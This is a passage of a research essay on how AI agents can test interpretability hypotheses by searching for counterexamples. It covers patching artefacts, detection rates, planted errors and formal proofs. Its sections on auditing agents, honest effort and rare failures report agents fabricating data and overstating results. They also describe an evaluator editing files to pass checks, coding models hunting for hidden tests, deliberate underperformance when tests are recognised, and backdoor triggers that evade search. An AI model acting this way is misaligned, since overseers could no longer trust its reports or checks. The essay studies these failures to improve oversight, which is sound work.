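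An abnormal state alone is not a reason to dismiss a result. Copying only h₃ produces (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal in ordinary runs. This is harmless because h₁ has no effect on the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a departure from normal activations harmless if it doesn't affect the computation in question, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. The same departure can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another, and the paper gives no general method for telling which it is.

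They found such departures with all three common methods they examined. Even a patch that uses only natural values can cause one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of r√2 from the centre. A departure may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In one of their constructed networks, a patch leaves the answer at A in some contexts but changes it to C in others where C would not normally appear.

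In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare each learned patch with an untrained patch that copies the whole activation at the same place. They found that learned directions often change the output more than copying the whole activation does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a direction trained on film reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to target the effect of the whole activation.

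An agent that optimises an intervention to break a hypothesis is also rewarded for large effects, so it is likely to find directions like these. Copying the whole activation is an easy but incomplete check on its report. In the small network, the suspicious patch and the whole-state patch change the output by exactly the same amount. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their comparison doesn't settle whether such effects are illusions. A more convincing follow-up is to find an ordinary input on which the hypothesis fails in the same way, because the intervention can't have caused that failure.

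### Failures that might be noise

Even a fair test can expose differences that the author of the hypothesis never meant to explain. Buck Shlegeris has defended average scores for this reason. In his view, an explanation of why a model performs well can leave out random interference, because understanding it would not help predict performance on new data. He would usually also leave out a heuristic that fires on some inputs without affecting average performance.

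A critic replied that such an explanation is wrong. If it implies that a replacement won't change the outputs, and they do change, its prediction is false, and anyone allowed to dismiss the change as noise can defend almost any claim. The neglected part may also matter on other inputs. A heuristic that does nothing useful on one set of inputs might be crucial on another, and a leftover memorised circuit that is harmless on the first set might ruin performance on the second.

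The critic has the better argument when the goal is to find counterexamples, because an agent can test the claim that "the rest is noise". If the claim is true, the failures should not cluster on recognisable inputs or come from a few identifiable components. The IOI circuit's failures to reproduce the model's errors do not look like noise, because Zhang and colleagues recovered most of those errors by restoring a small set of missing computations. Shlegeris's exemption is reasonable if the hypothesis states in advance how large the noise can be and a search finds no pattern in it.

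### Blaming the test and narrowing the claim

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. In a patching experiment, these assumptions include that the code is correct and that the replacement activations are suitable, so someone who wants to keep a hypothesis can always blame one of them.

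The practical answer is to test the suspect assumption separately. Accounts of circuits often assume, for instance, that a head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one head at a time generally can't test this. Suppose that head A feeds head B, that the numbers a and b summarise their outputs, and that b = ma + c whenever B responds normally. Patching A moves both numbers along this line. Patching B leaves a at its usual value, a₀. The expression

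(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in both experiments, so adding any multiple of it to a hypothesis changes none of the predictions tested so far. It can change the prediction for patching both heads together. If that prediction fails, the roles assigned to the heads may still be right, and only the assumption that their effects carry over may be wrong.

Kadu and colleagues then tested the assumption on one connection in the IOI circuit. They measured the effect of switching a name mover's output between two fixed values, and checked whether changing an S-inhibition head altered that effect. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met their criteria in all eight templates. They call the result exploratory, but it makes a failure harder to blame on that assumption.

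A defender can also accept the result and narrow the claim. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described this in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imagined classroom discussion of Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube with a cubic hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One student responds that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron but a monster. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". It can protect a claim from every counterexample, but each use reduces what the claim rules out.

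A defender of the IOI circuit could similarly respond to the failures with kisses and necklaces by saying that the circuit was never meant to cover romantic objects. This would be legitimate if the narrower claim led to new predictions that someone then tested. For example, it implies that the circuit will also fail on sentences about a love letter but work on sentences about a spanner. The known failures already count against the narrower claim, because two of the ten worst-matched sentences involve a basketball.

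A better example is Claude's revision of its claim about a head in Llama-3-8B, which it first described as the main route and then as a backup, because the narrower claim led to a new prediction that HyVE tested and confirmed. Narrowing is also reasonable when it corrects a careless statement of scope, provided that a tester can tell which inputs the new scope covers before running the model. This is possible with a scope like "sentences about people" but not "sentences on which the circuit works". In either case, the agent should search again on new inputs, since the old failures helped shape the narrower claim.

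### Auditing the agents' reports

People need to know that the agent's report is accurate before they argue about scope or noise. In *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire wrote that some of its own research agents generated synthetic data when they could not get real data, some presented poor results as successes, and some mistook bugs for breakthroughs. The last error is especially dangerous in a search for counterexamples, because a bug that breaks the model can look like a dramatic refutation.

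More capable models also overstate their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, but achieved only 15% and 2% of its gain. Their write-ups made these results sound better than they were.

Other agents can catch some of these errors. *The Story is Not the Science* tested MechEvalAgent, an evaluator built on Claude Code that reads a project's report, runs its code and works through a checklist. Agents had produced 20 of the 30 interpretability projects in the test, ten replicating published work and ten studying open questions, and humans had written the other ten. The evaluator agreed with human experts on over 80% of the judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and raised 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about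 45% when the researchers withheld the code or prevented the evaluator from running it.

Some of the problems were serious. In a replication of the IOI work, an agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, even though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, ablating the supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. The experts had noticed only that the justification was insufficient.

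Not all of the 51 extra issues are of this kind, since many of the disagreements concerned repeated blocks of code, which are untidy but don't make a result wrong. The evaluator also assessed each project three times, and an item failed if any one of those assessments failed it. The three experts were authors on the paper, and only one of them judged each project. They also caught errors that the evaluator missed, such as an agent presenting a neuron's score as general support when it had calculated the score from a translation task alone.

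The evaluator needs supervision too. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and sometimes altered code it was supposed to rerun unchanged. The researchers restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. The same precautions would suit an agent that checks counterexamples, which should also rerun the reported case on an untouched copy of the model.

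## How much a failed search supports the hypothesis

Often the agent tries inputs and interventions until its budget runs out and finds no counterexample. This could happen because the hypothesis is true, or because it is false and the agent missed the cases where it fails.

Bayes' rule turns this into a number. Let p be the probability someone gives the hypothesis before the search, and let d be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds a counterexample if the hypothesis is false. Suppose there are no false alarms, so a true hypothesis always survives. A false one survives with probability 1 − d, so the probability that the hypothesis is true after a failed search is

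p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If p is 0.3, the results are:

| Detection rate | Chance that a false hypothesis survives | Belief after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 91% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.98 |

A failed search multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 1/(1 − d), where d is the detection rate. At a detection rate of 0.9, the odds rise tenfold, from 3:7 to 30:7. Raising the rate from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by ten again, the same factor as raising it from 0 to 0.9.

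The starting value should reflect how often similar hypotheses turn out to be false. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures picked at random from recent mathematics papers. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. Some of the counterexamples are probably mistaken and others only exploit loose wording, but mathematicians' conjectures evidently can't be assumed true. Published circuits don't look more reliable, since all four circuits from trained models failed Shi and Beltran-Velez's equivalence test.

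If the search has a false alarm rate a, a true hypothesis survives with probability 1 − a, and the formula becomes

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives figures for a small coding model that judges whether programs contain a bug. After fine-tuning, it called 66% of the buggy programs buggy and 80% of the correct ones correct, so d is 0.66 and a, the false alarm rate, is 0.2. If the model calls a program correct, someone who thought the program had a 0.3 probability of being correct should raise that to 0.50. If the model gave no false alarms, they should raise it to 0.56. A failed search supports the hypothesis only if d is greater than a. In the proposed division of labour, someone checks every reported counterexample, which should keep a close to zero, so the calculations below ignore it.

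### Popper and Mayo on surviving a test

Popper rejected this kind of calculation. He held that surviving a serious attempt at refutation corroborates a hypothesis, which means only that it has stood up well so far, not that it is probable. He pointed out that the more a hypothesis rules out, the less probable and more testable it is. A causal scrubbing hypothesis that treats the whole model as one node is certainly true, but no search could corroborate it because it rules out nothing.

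This is a good reason not to value hypotheses by their probability alone. But someone deciding whether to rely on a hypothesis needs an estimate of the chance that it is wrong, and corroboration doesn't provide one.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, agrees with Popper that only serious tests count, and uses error rates to define which tests are serious. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were. A search with a detection rate of 0.09 fails this requirement, so by this standard its failure to find a counterexample is no evidence for the hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives nearly the same result, raising belief in the hypothesis only from 0.30 to 0.32.

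The Bayesian and severe-testing accounts disagree about hypotheses that were unlikely from the start. Suppose someone tests 100 hypotheses, only one of which is true, with a search that finds counterexamples to 90% of the false ones. The true hypothesis survives along with about ten false ones, so each survivor has about a 9% chance of being true. Mayo objects to using the share of true hypotheses in a pool as evidence about a particular one, and would say that each survivor has passed an equally severe test. Still, anyone who relied on all eleven survivors would be wrong about ten of them.

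Mayo's account usefully ties severity to a particular error. A search that uses only IOI sentences about people might be very good at detecting that a name mover head copies the wrong name, but it could not detect that the head fails on company names. A single value of d averages over errors like these, so reporting the detection rate for each kind of error is more informative.

### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

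A failed search doesn't reveal its own detection rate. Testers can estimate the rate by giving the agent planted false hypotheses, which they know to be wrong, and counting how many it refutes. They could proceed as follows:

1. Start with a true hypothesis, for example about an InterpBench model, whose circuit they know.
2. Change one thing. They could assign a role to the wrong head, leave out a backup head, replace a feature with one that usually agrees with it, or widen the scope.
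3. Confirm that the altered hypothesis is false by finding a case where it fails by more than the tolerance.
4. Mix the altered hypotheses with true ones, and give the agent the same instructions and budget as in a real search.
5. Check every counterexample the agent reports, and count the share of false hypotheses it refuted.

Researchers already do this with programs and theorems. *Honesty Is a Race* creates buggy programs by changing correct solutions to Python exercises in one place, such as by swapping a comparison, shifting a constant by one or removing a condition. It keeps only programs that fail at least one hidden test, which leaves 7,358 bugs. It also trains the model on correct programs so that the model doesn't learn to call everything buggy.

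*Learning to Disprove* (2026) makes false statements out of true theorems. It does this by dropping an assumption, and has produced about 575,000 altered theorems, according to *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). Dropping an assumption is also a good way to alter mechanistic hypotheses, because it makes a claim too broad, and overly broad claims are a common mistake in interpretability. But some theorems remain true without the assumption, so the third step is necessary.

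A small set of planted hypotheses gives only a rough estimate of d. If the agent refutes 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. A failed search would then raise a prior of 0.3 to somewhere between about 0.57 and 0.97, which ranges from barely more likely than not to nearly certain.

The average miss rate is a better single number to use than the best guess for d. If all detection rates were equally likely beforehand, refuting 18 of 20 planted hypotheses gives an average miss rate of 3/22, or about 14%. The belief is then 0.76, compared with 0.81 if d is assumed to be exactly 0.9. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 0.99, the agent would have to refute 299 planted hypotheses without missing any.

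### Detection rates in programming and mathematics

So far, we have learned little about d from studies of agents that test mechanistic hypotheses, because neither HyVE's evaluation nor *Mechanist* reported how often the agents caught false claims. The closest measurements come from programming.

REFUTE, a benchmark from February 2025, tests whether models can break incorrect programs from the competition site Codeforces. The model has to write code that produces a valid input on which the incorrect program and a correct one give different outputs. The best models broke fewer than 9% of the programs, although their competition ratings suggested they could solve up to 48% of the problems themselves. These figures describe models from early 2025, such as o3-mini, though *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* still cited them in October 2026.

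A year later, scores on a similar task were much higher. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that studies a program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and then writes an input to make it fail. The target programs had passed a weaker set of tests but failed the official ones.

| Model | Programs broken |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% |
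| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning | 23.8% |

CodeHacker used different programs and gave the models more help, so the improvement since REFUTE is not all due to better models. Its choice of targets is worth copying, because a mechanistic hypothesis has usually survived its author's own tests before it reaches the searching agent. Planted hypotheses should therefore also have passed some weaker test, such as an ordinary causal scrubbing run.

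The rate also depends on the task. When *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) asked models for test cases that trigger a bug, only 48.4% of GPT-5's were valid, compared with 34.6% of DeepSeek's and 30.5% of Claude's.

By 2026, AI systems had refuted famous mathematical conjectures, including the Erdős unit distance conjecture. A list of such successes doesn't give a detection rate, because it leaves out the false conjectures on which the search failed. Jenne and Brown's random sample of 200 conjectures gives a better idea of that rate. They made three passes, and after each of the first two they gave the unresolved conjectures to a stronger model or version, along with the earlier attempts. The passes produced 49, 15 and 6 counterexamples. If all 70 are correct, the first pass found at most 70% of the counterexamples that existed, since the later passes found another 21 and may have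 missed more.

The counterexamples from the third pass were also more sophisticated. A model reviewed them all and judged that about 60% of those from the first two passes were standard examples any specialist would try, while five of the six from the third pass involved a non-obvious choice. A search that quickly refutes many hypotheses may therefore have found only the easy errors.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

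An agent's detection rate for planted errors applies to real hypotheses only if the agent finds naturally occurring errors just as often. There are several reasons to expect it to find planted errors more often.

In the third step of the planting procedure, testers keep a false hypothesis only if they can show that it is false, which excludes errors that nobody knows how to expose. They need this check because they might otherwise count a true hypothesis as a miss, but it means the resulting rate applies only to errors that somebody can find.

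Planted errors also tend to be small changes to something correct, while a real hypothesis may be fundamentally wrong. Software engineers use planted changes to judge test suites, and call the share that a suite catches its mutation score. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined whether suites built to satisfy criteria like this one catch real faults in programs written by language models. On a set of simple Python exercises, suites built using the mutation score caught about 1% of the faults in Claude Haiku 4.5's programs, and about 8% after the researchers added checks based on each task's written description. Even with explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger the faults, the suites caught at most about 30%.

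One likely explanation is that tests based on a program's current behaviour detect later changes but not existing faults. Similarly, a searching agent might notice every departure from a published circuit without noticing that the published circuit is wrong. The problem is worse if the agent has memorised the circuit, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had with IOI, because it can then spot an altered head without running an experiment.

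Hints can also raise the measured rate. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a language model caught 20 of 29 real bugs (69%), while existing tests written by people caught 5. But the model had seen a description of each bug and the code that fixed it, so its result doesn't show how often it would find an unknown bug. A planted hypothesis could give a similar hint if the altered part is oddly specific or worded differently from the rest.

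Finally, an agent can refute a planted hypothesis on a technicality. Several of the counterexamples in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* were trivial objects that the mathematicians had probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single vertex. If the agent refutes the hypothesis by feeding the model an empty prompt, the testers have learned little about whether the agent can tell that the hypothesis names the wrong attention head. They should word the hypothesis to exclude such cases and record which error the agent found.

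Errors that researchers actually made are better test material because they seemed right to competent people. For example, the first IOI circuit lacked the backup name movers, and the first account of the parenthesis model's horizon check ignored some of a head's attention. But the testers would have to recreate these errors in new models, because agents may remember the published corrections.

### Repeated searches by similar agents

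Repeating the search can raise the detection rate. If five searches each have a detection rate of 0.5 and miss errors independently, the chance that all five miss an error is 0.5^5, or about 0.03, so their combined detection rate is 0.97. Five failures would then raise a belief of 0.3 in the hypothesis to 0.93. But if the five searches always find or miss the same errors, the combined rate is still 0.5 and the belief rises only to 0.46.

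Real agents will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each search finds them with probability 0.9. The other half are hard, and each search finds them with probability 0.1. A single search still has an average detection rate of 0.5. The chance that five searches all miss is

½ × 0.1^5 + ½ × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.295,

so the combined rate is 0.70, even though the searches are independent for any given error. The first search finds most of the easy errors, and the next four mostly repeat its failures on the hard ones. The belief rises to 0.59 instead of 0.93.

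Copies of one model are likely to share more than this. They have the same training data and tend to generate the same inputs, and a mistake in their shared instructions affects all of them. Jenne and colleagues warn that the model that proposed a solution and the new instance that reviewed it may make the same mathematical errors.

Adding a different search method can help more than adding another copy of the same agent. In REFUTE, most models did worse overall when told to search with randomised inputs, but they also broke 6% of the programs they had previously failed to break. That is a large gain given that the best score was below 9%. CodeHacker's specialised method for programs that use hashing applied to only about 0.4% of the programs, but it broke all of those. For mechanistic hypotheses, people could combine an agent that writes unusual inputs with a greedy search over sets of heads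 and an automatic search for directions to patch. Testers can measure how much each method adds by trying every method on the same planted hypotheses and recording which errors each one finds.

### Checking that the agent tried and reported honestly

The detection rate depends on how much effort the agent puts into the search. In CodeHacker, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs with reasoning and 23.8% without it. If these were detection rates for mechanistic hypotheses, a failed search would raise belief in a hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.55 with reasoning, but only to 0.36 without it. An agent that worked hard on the planted hypotheses and took shortcuts on the real ones would make a failed search on the real ones look like much stronger evidence than it is.

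A long report of a failed search is poor evidence that the agent searched thoroughly. In the first pass of *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, the models could search the web, and some answers seemed to focus on reviewing the literature instead of attempting the problem. The researchers removed web access for the later passes. Unsuccessful attempts often looked productive, with a median of five to eight statements and proofs, depending on the pass. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements proved in it predicted whether the next pass would succeed.

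Agents may also look for the answer instead of deriving it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard problems from software projects and found that nearly every model tried to obtain the existing solution. The models looked through the project's history, recovered deleted data and searched the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Most attempts occurred on the hardest problems. An agent with access to the file listing the planted errors could likewise get a perfect score, but no such file exists for a real hypothesis.

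A reward scheme can give an agent more for saying that a claim is correct than for trying to refute it, even when the agent knows the claim is false. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the model earns 0.3 for calling any program correct, r for a valid counterexample to a buggy program, and nothing otherwise. Before fine-tuning, 61% of one model's counterexamples were valid. At that rate, trying to refute a program that it knows is buggy earns 0.61r on average, so the model earns more by calling the program correct if r is below 0.49.

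Giving the agent no reward for reporting that it found no counterexample would remove this incentive. It would also encourage the agent to report doubtful counterexamples, but that is the less harmful error as long as reports are easy to check.

An agent might also deliberately hold back on real hypotheses, for example because it recognises the planted ones as a test. If it detects 90% of the planted errors but only 20% of real ones, people will assign a surviving hypothesis a probability of 0.81 when it should be 0.35. Testers can make the planted hypotheses harder to recognise by mixing them with real ones throughout the project, instead of testing the agent once at the start. They can also compare how many interventions and how much compute the agent used on each group. This comparison catches an agent that does less work on the real hypotheses, but not one that does equal work and leaves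 out what it found.

### Rare failures

If a search tests n independent random samples and finds no failure, people can be 95% confident that the hypothesis fails on less than roughly 3/n of inputs. If the failure rate is r, the chance that n samples contain no failure is (1 − r)^n, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. The limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3% for a thousand samples and three in a million for a million samples.

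The limit can still be far too high. Suppose the model behaves differently on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random samples include at least one such input is

1 − (1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. After such a search, a belief of 0.3 that there is no such trigger should rise only to about 0.3002. It would take about three billion samples to have a 95% chance of finding it. Yet a model that answered a billion similar requests a day would encounter the trigger about once a day. If an attacker chose the trigger, the frequency in ordinary use wouldn't matter, because the attacker could enter it at any time.

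A directed search can do much better than random sampling if near misses provide clues. For example, if part of a trigger phrase slightly raises an activation, an agent can build up the phrase one word at a time. Barez and Wu describe a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain year, and the year is also easy to vary once someone thinks of it.

Some triggers may give no such clues. In principle, a model could compute a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a scrambled code that nobody can practically reverse, and misbehave only when the hash matches a stored value. Changing the prompt until the hash gets closer to the stored value wouldn't work, because similar prompts have unrelated hashes. Even someone who fully understood the mechanism might be unable to write a prompt that activates it.

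The agent could still reveal the bad behaviour by finding the component that signals a match and switching it on. This is an advantage of looking inside the model, but one could object that the intervention put the model in a state that no known input produces. To answer this, the agent would have to show how the component computes its signal from the prompt, not just that a large change to an activation causes the behaviour.

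### Claims that a model has no harmful mechanism

The claim that a model contains no mechanism for harmful behaviour is the hardest to support with a failed search. From the claim "these 26 heads perform the indirect object identification task", an agent can work out which heads to alter, which sentences to use and what should happen. The claim "no part of this model works towards a harmful goal" covers every component and every input, and gives no indication of where a failure would be. Testing it also requires a definition of harm precise enough for people to agree on what would refute the claim.

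The detection rate is also hard to measure. Researchers can plant harmful mechanisms by training models to misbehave in response to a trigger, but these may differ from the mechanisms that arise in ordinary training or that an attacker designs. Suppose the search finds 90% of the possible kinds of harmful mechanism 99% of the time and never finds the other 10%, with each kind equally likely. The overall detection rate is 0.89. Repeating the search can't raise it above 0.9, so a belief that started at 0.3 can't rise above 0.81. If all the planted examples belong to the first group, researchers will estimate the rate at 0.99 and raise the belief to 0.98.

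Nobody knows the real proportions. People can reasonably guess how a claim about a grammatical task might be wrong. This is harder for harmful mechanisms, because the undetectable kinds are by definition missing from past experience. A model that recognises tests makes the problem worse, because it may behave differently during the search than in use.

The claim that a model has no harmful mechanism needs more support than most. Being 98% confident may be enough to publish an account of a circuit, but it leaves a 2% chance that a widely used model has a dangerous flaw. Researchers can make progress by testing narrower claims, such as that the model doesn't write less secure code when the date changes. These claims have a defined scope, and researchers can plant realistic errors to measure how well the search finds them. But the results establish the general claim only if they cover every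 kind of harmful mechanism.

### Rival hypotheses that survive the same tests

So far the calculation has treated "the hypothesis is false" as a single possibility, but the search may be unable to detect one particular way of being false. Suppose hypotheses A and B each start with a probability of 0.3 and make the same predictions for every test the agent can run. Other explanations share the remaining 0.4, and the agent refutes them with probability 0.9. After a failed search, the probability of A is

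0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.47.

Even a perfect search for the other errors would raise it only to 0.5. The agent can distinguish A from B only by finding an input or intervention for which their predictions differ.

Rival explanations are common in small networks that researchers can analyse completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues listed the possible explanations of small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states.

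A larger search can provide weaker support for a hypothesis if it gives the person more freedom to fit the hypothesis to the network. To test an algorithm by interchange interventions, researchers need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, arbitrarily complicated mappings can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object identification (IOI) task with randomly initialised language models, which could not do the task at all.

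Interchange interventions can still test a hypothesis, but only if the mapping between the hypothesis's variables and the network's activations is too simple to do the computation itself, and its author fixes it before the agent searches. If the author can fit a new complicated mapping after each counterexample, the hypothesis rules out almost nothing, and a failed search gives it little support.

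Another common way to choose between rivals is to prefer the smallest circuit, but "smallest" has several meanings. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, which always outputs x2, the circuit {v1, v2, v3} computes the right answer, and removing any one node breaks it, so it counts as minimal under a test that removes one node at a time. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which computes the right answer alone. The circuit {v2, v4} passes a stricter test, because no smaller part of it works, yet it has twice as many nodes as {v1}.

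Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time does give a circuit with no removable part, provided that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Some of their formal guarantees meet this requirement under certain conditions. Plain agreement with the model doesn't, because the circuit {v1} matches the toy network but the larger circuit {v1, v2} doesn't.

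Hadad and colleagues also suggest a way to find what the surviving circuits have in common. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If an agent proves that a single head is a blocking set, then every faithful circuit must include that head, and people can rely on this without knowing which circuit is right.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how people use the hypothesis. Two accounts that make the same predictions for every IOI sentence are equally useful for predicting the model's answers to those sentences. But they may make different predictions about what happens when someone fine-tunes the model or removes a component, and then choosing the wrong account could cause problems.

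### Where proof can replace search

A correct proof covers every case within its scope, including those no agent would have tried, so it doesn't depend on a detection rate.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. They mainly tested transformers with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, which read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so the researchers could run them all. The average accuracy across 151 trained networks was 99.92%. Running every input proves a network's accuracy, but the proof is long, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length.

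The explanation of the network makes a shorter proof possible. The head attends more to larger numbers, with the weight rising by a factor of about 3.4 for each step, and copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues prove that they need to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such sequence that keeps a longer list's largest and last numbers and takes its other number from that list, it must also be right on the full list. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, and the proof still guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

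The proof assumes the worst about the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing replaces a neglected component's activation with a random one, but the proof uses the most damaging value, which an adversarial search could at best match.

Short proofs give weak guarantees when they rely on worst-case assumptions. For example, suppose y is either −10 or 10, and one component adds y to the output while another adds −y. The two contributions always sum to 0, but if a proof bounds each one separately, it must use −10 for both, so it shows only that the sum is at least −20. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten their proof further. With about a sixteenth as much computation, the best proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 70%, and some of the simplest guaranteed almost nothing. More faithful explanations tended to give better guarantees,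 so a strong guarantee is evidence for the explanation. A weak one may just mean that the proof's assumptions were too pessimistic.

The errors also build up from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to construct proofs automatically with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. If a layer can stretch a difference in its input by at most a factor of K, then

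error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error.

With K = 3 and a new error of 1 in each layer, the limit grows from 1 to 4, 13 and 40 over four layers. Real errors may partly cancel, but the limit must hold even if they don't. The researchers tried the method on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. They got useful guarantees for individual MLP layers, but not for the whole model.

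Image networks are easier to verify because small changes to the pixels form a continuous region. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) look for the pixels that can vary slightly without changing the network's answer. They report results for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. The verifier often runs out of time on networks of this size.

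| Work | Network | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Transformer with about 8,300 parameters | Average accuracy of at least 95.3% over all inputs |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Language model with 33 million parameters | Nothing useful for the whole model |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image networks | A circuit stays within the tolerance for small changes to a batch of images |
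| De Palma and colleagues | Image network with about 230,000 ReLUs | Changing certain pixels of one image slightly doesn't change the answer |

These guarantees differ in whether they exclude rare failures. A guarantee of at least 95.3% average accuracy allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million possible inputs, so it can't rule out a trigger. The guarantees for image networks exclude every failure within their regions, but those regions are tiny compared with all the images the network might receive.

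De Palma and colleagues also separate searches that run out of time from those that find a counterexample. Each query ends in a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, "unknown". Earlier methods treated pixels with an unknown result as if the verifier had found a counterexample for them, and so counted them as important to the answer. In a small example with nine inputs, the old method lists the sixth, seventh and ninth as important, although it has a counterexample only for the sixth. The new method marks the seventh as unknown and lets it vary in later queries, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for the eighth and ninth as well.

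A searching agent should report its results in the same three groups. It may be able to prove that a hypothesis holds for part of its scope, for instance by running the model on every IOI sentence that the templates can generate with a fixed list of names. The detection rate then matters only for the rest of the scope.

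## Whether people should state the hypotheses and AI should test them

The testing methods don't require a person to write the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing gives a hypothesis the same score whoever wrote it, and a counterexample refutes a machine's claim as well as a person's. Any argument for having people state the hypotheses and AI test them therefore needs a different reason.

### The case for the division

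A person who writes a hypothesis understands it, and still understands it after revising it in response to a counterexample. If an agent writes the hypothesis, a person has to study it before relying on it, and may accept it just because it reads well.

The division also saves people time. In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them. In one of Tan's examples, an agent "validated" an IOI-style circuit by checking only whether components appeared in a list, without running the model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. The problem extends beyond interpretability. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026)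 calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

A counterexample is easier to review than a whole project, because people need to check only one case rather than a plan, code and conclusions. When a search fails, they have no such case to check. Tan, who helped to build MechEvalAgent, said in the talk that the team did not know how to evaluate it.

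Finally, an agent whose job is to refute a claim has less reason to tell its user what they want to hear. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should mainly look for ways a claim can fail. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006), and the second found no association (p = 0.855).

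These results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.06 points, which includes the first agent's estimate. Its analysis was less precise, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. An agent told to undermine a claim can therefore succeed by running a weak test. Weak tests are less of a danger in a search for counterexamples, because the agent has to produce a case that contradicts the hypothesis. But they are still a danger when the hypothesis predicts an effect, because a careless ablation may fail to show one.

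Fa and Culjak also argue that serious attempts at refutation used to take time that scientists preferred to spend on the next paper. With agents, these attempts take scientists almost no time, so scientists have less excuse for leaving them out. Fa and Culjak want publishers to require a runnable analysis with each submission and to encourage reviewers to use agents that try to refute the submission's main claim.

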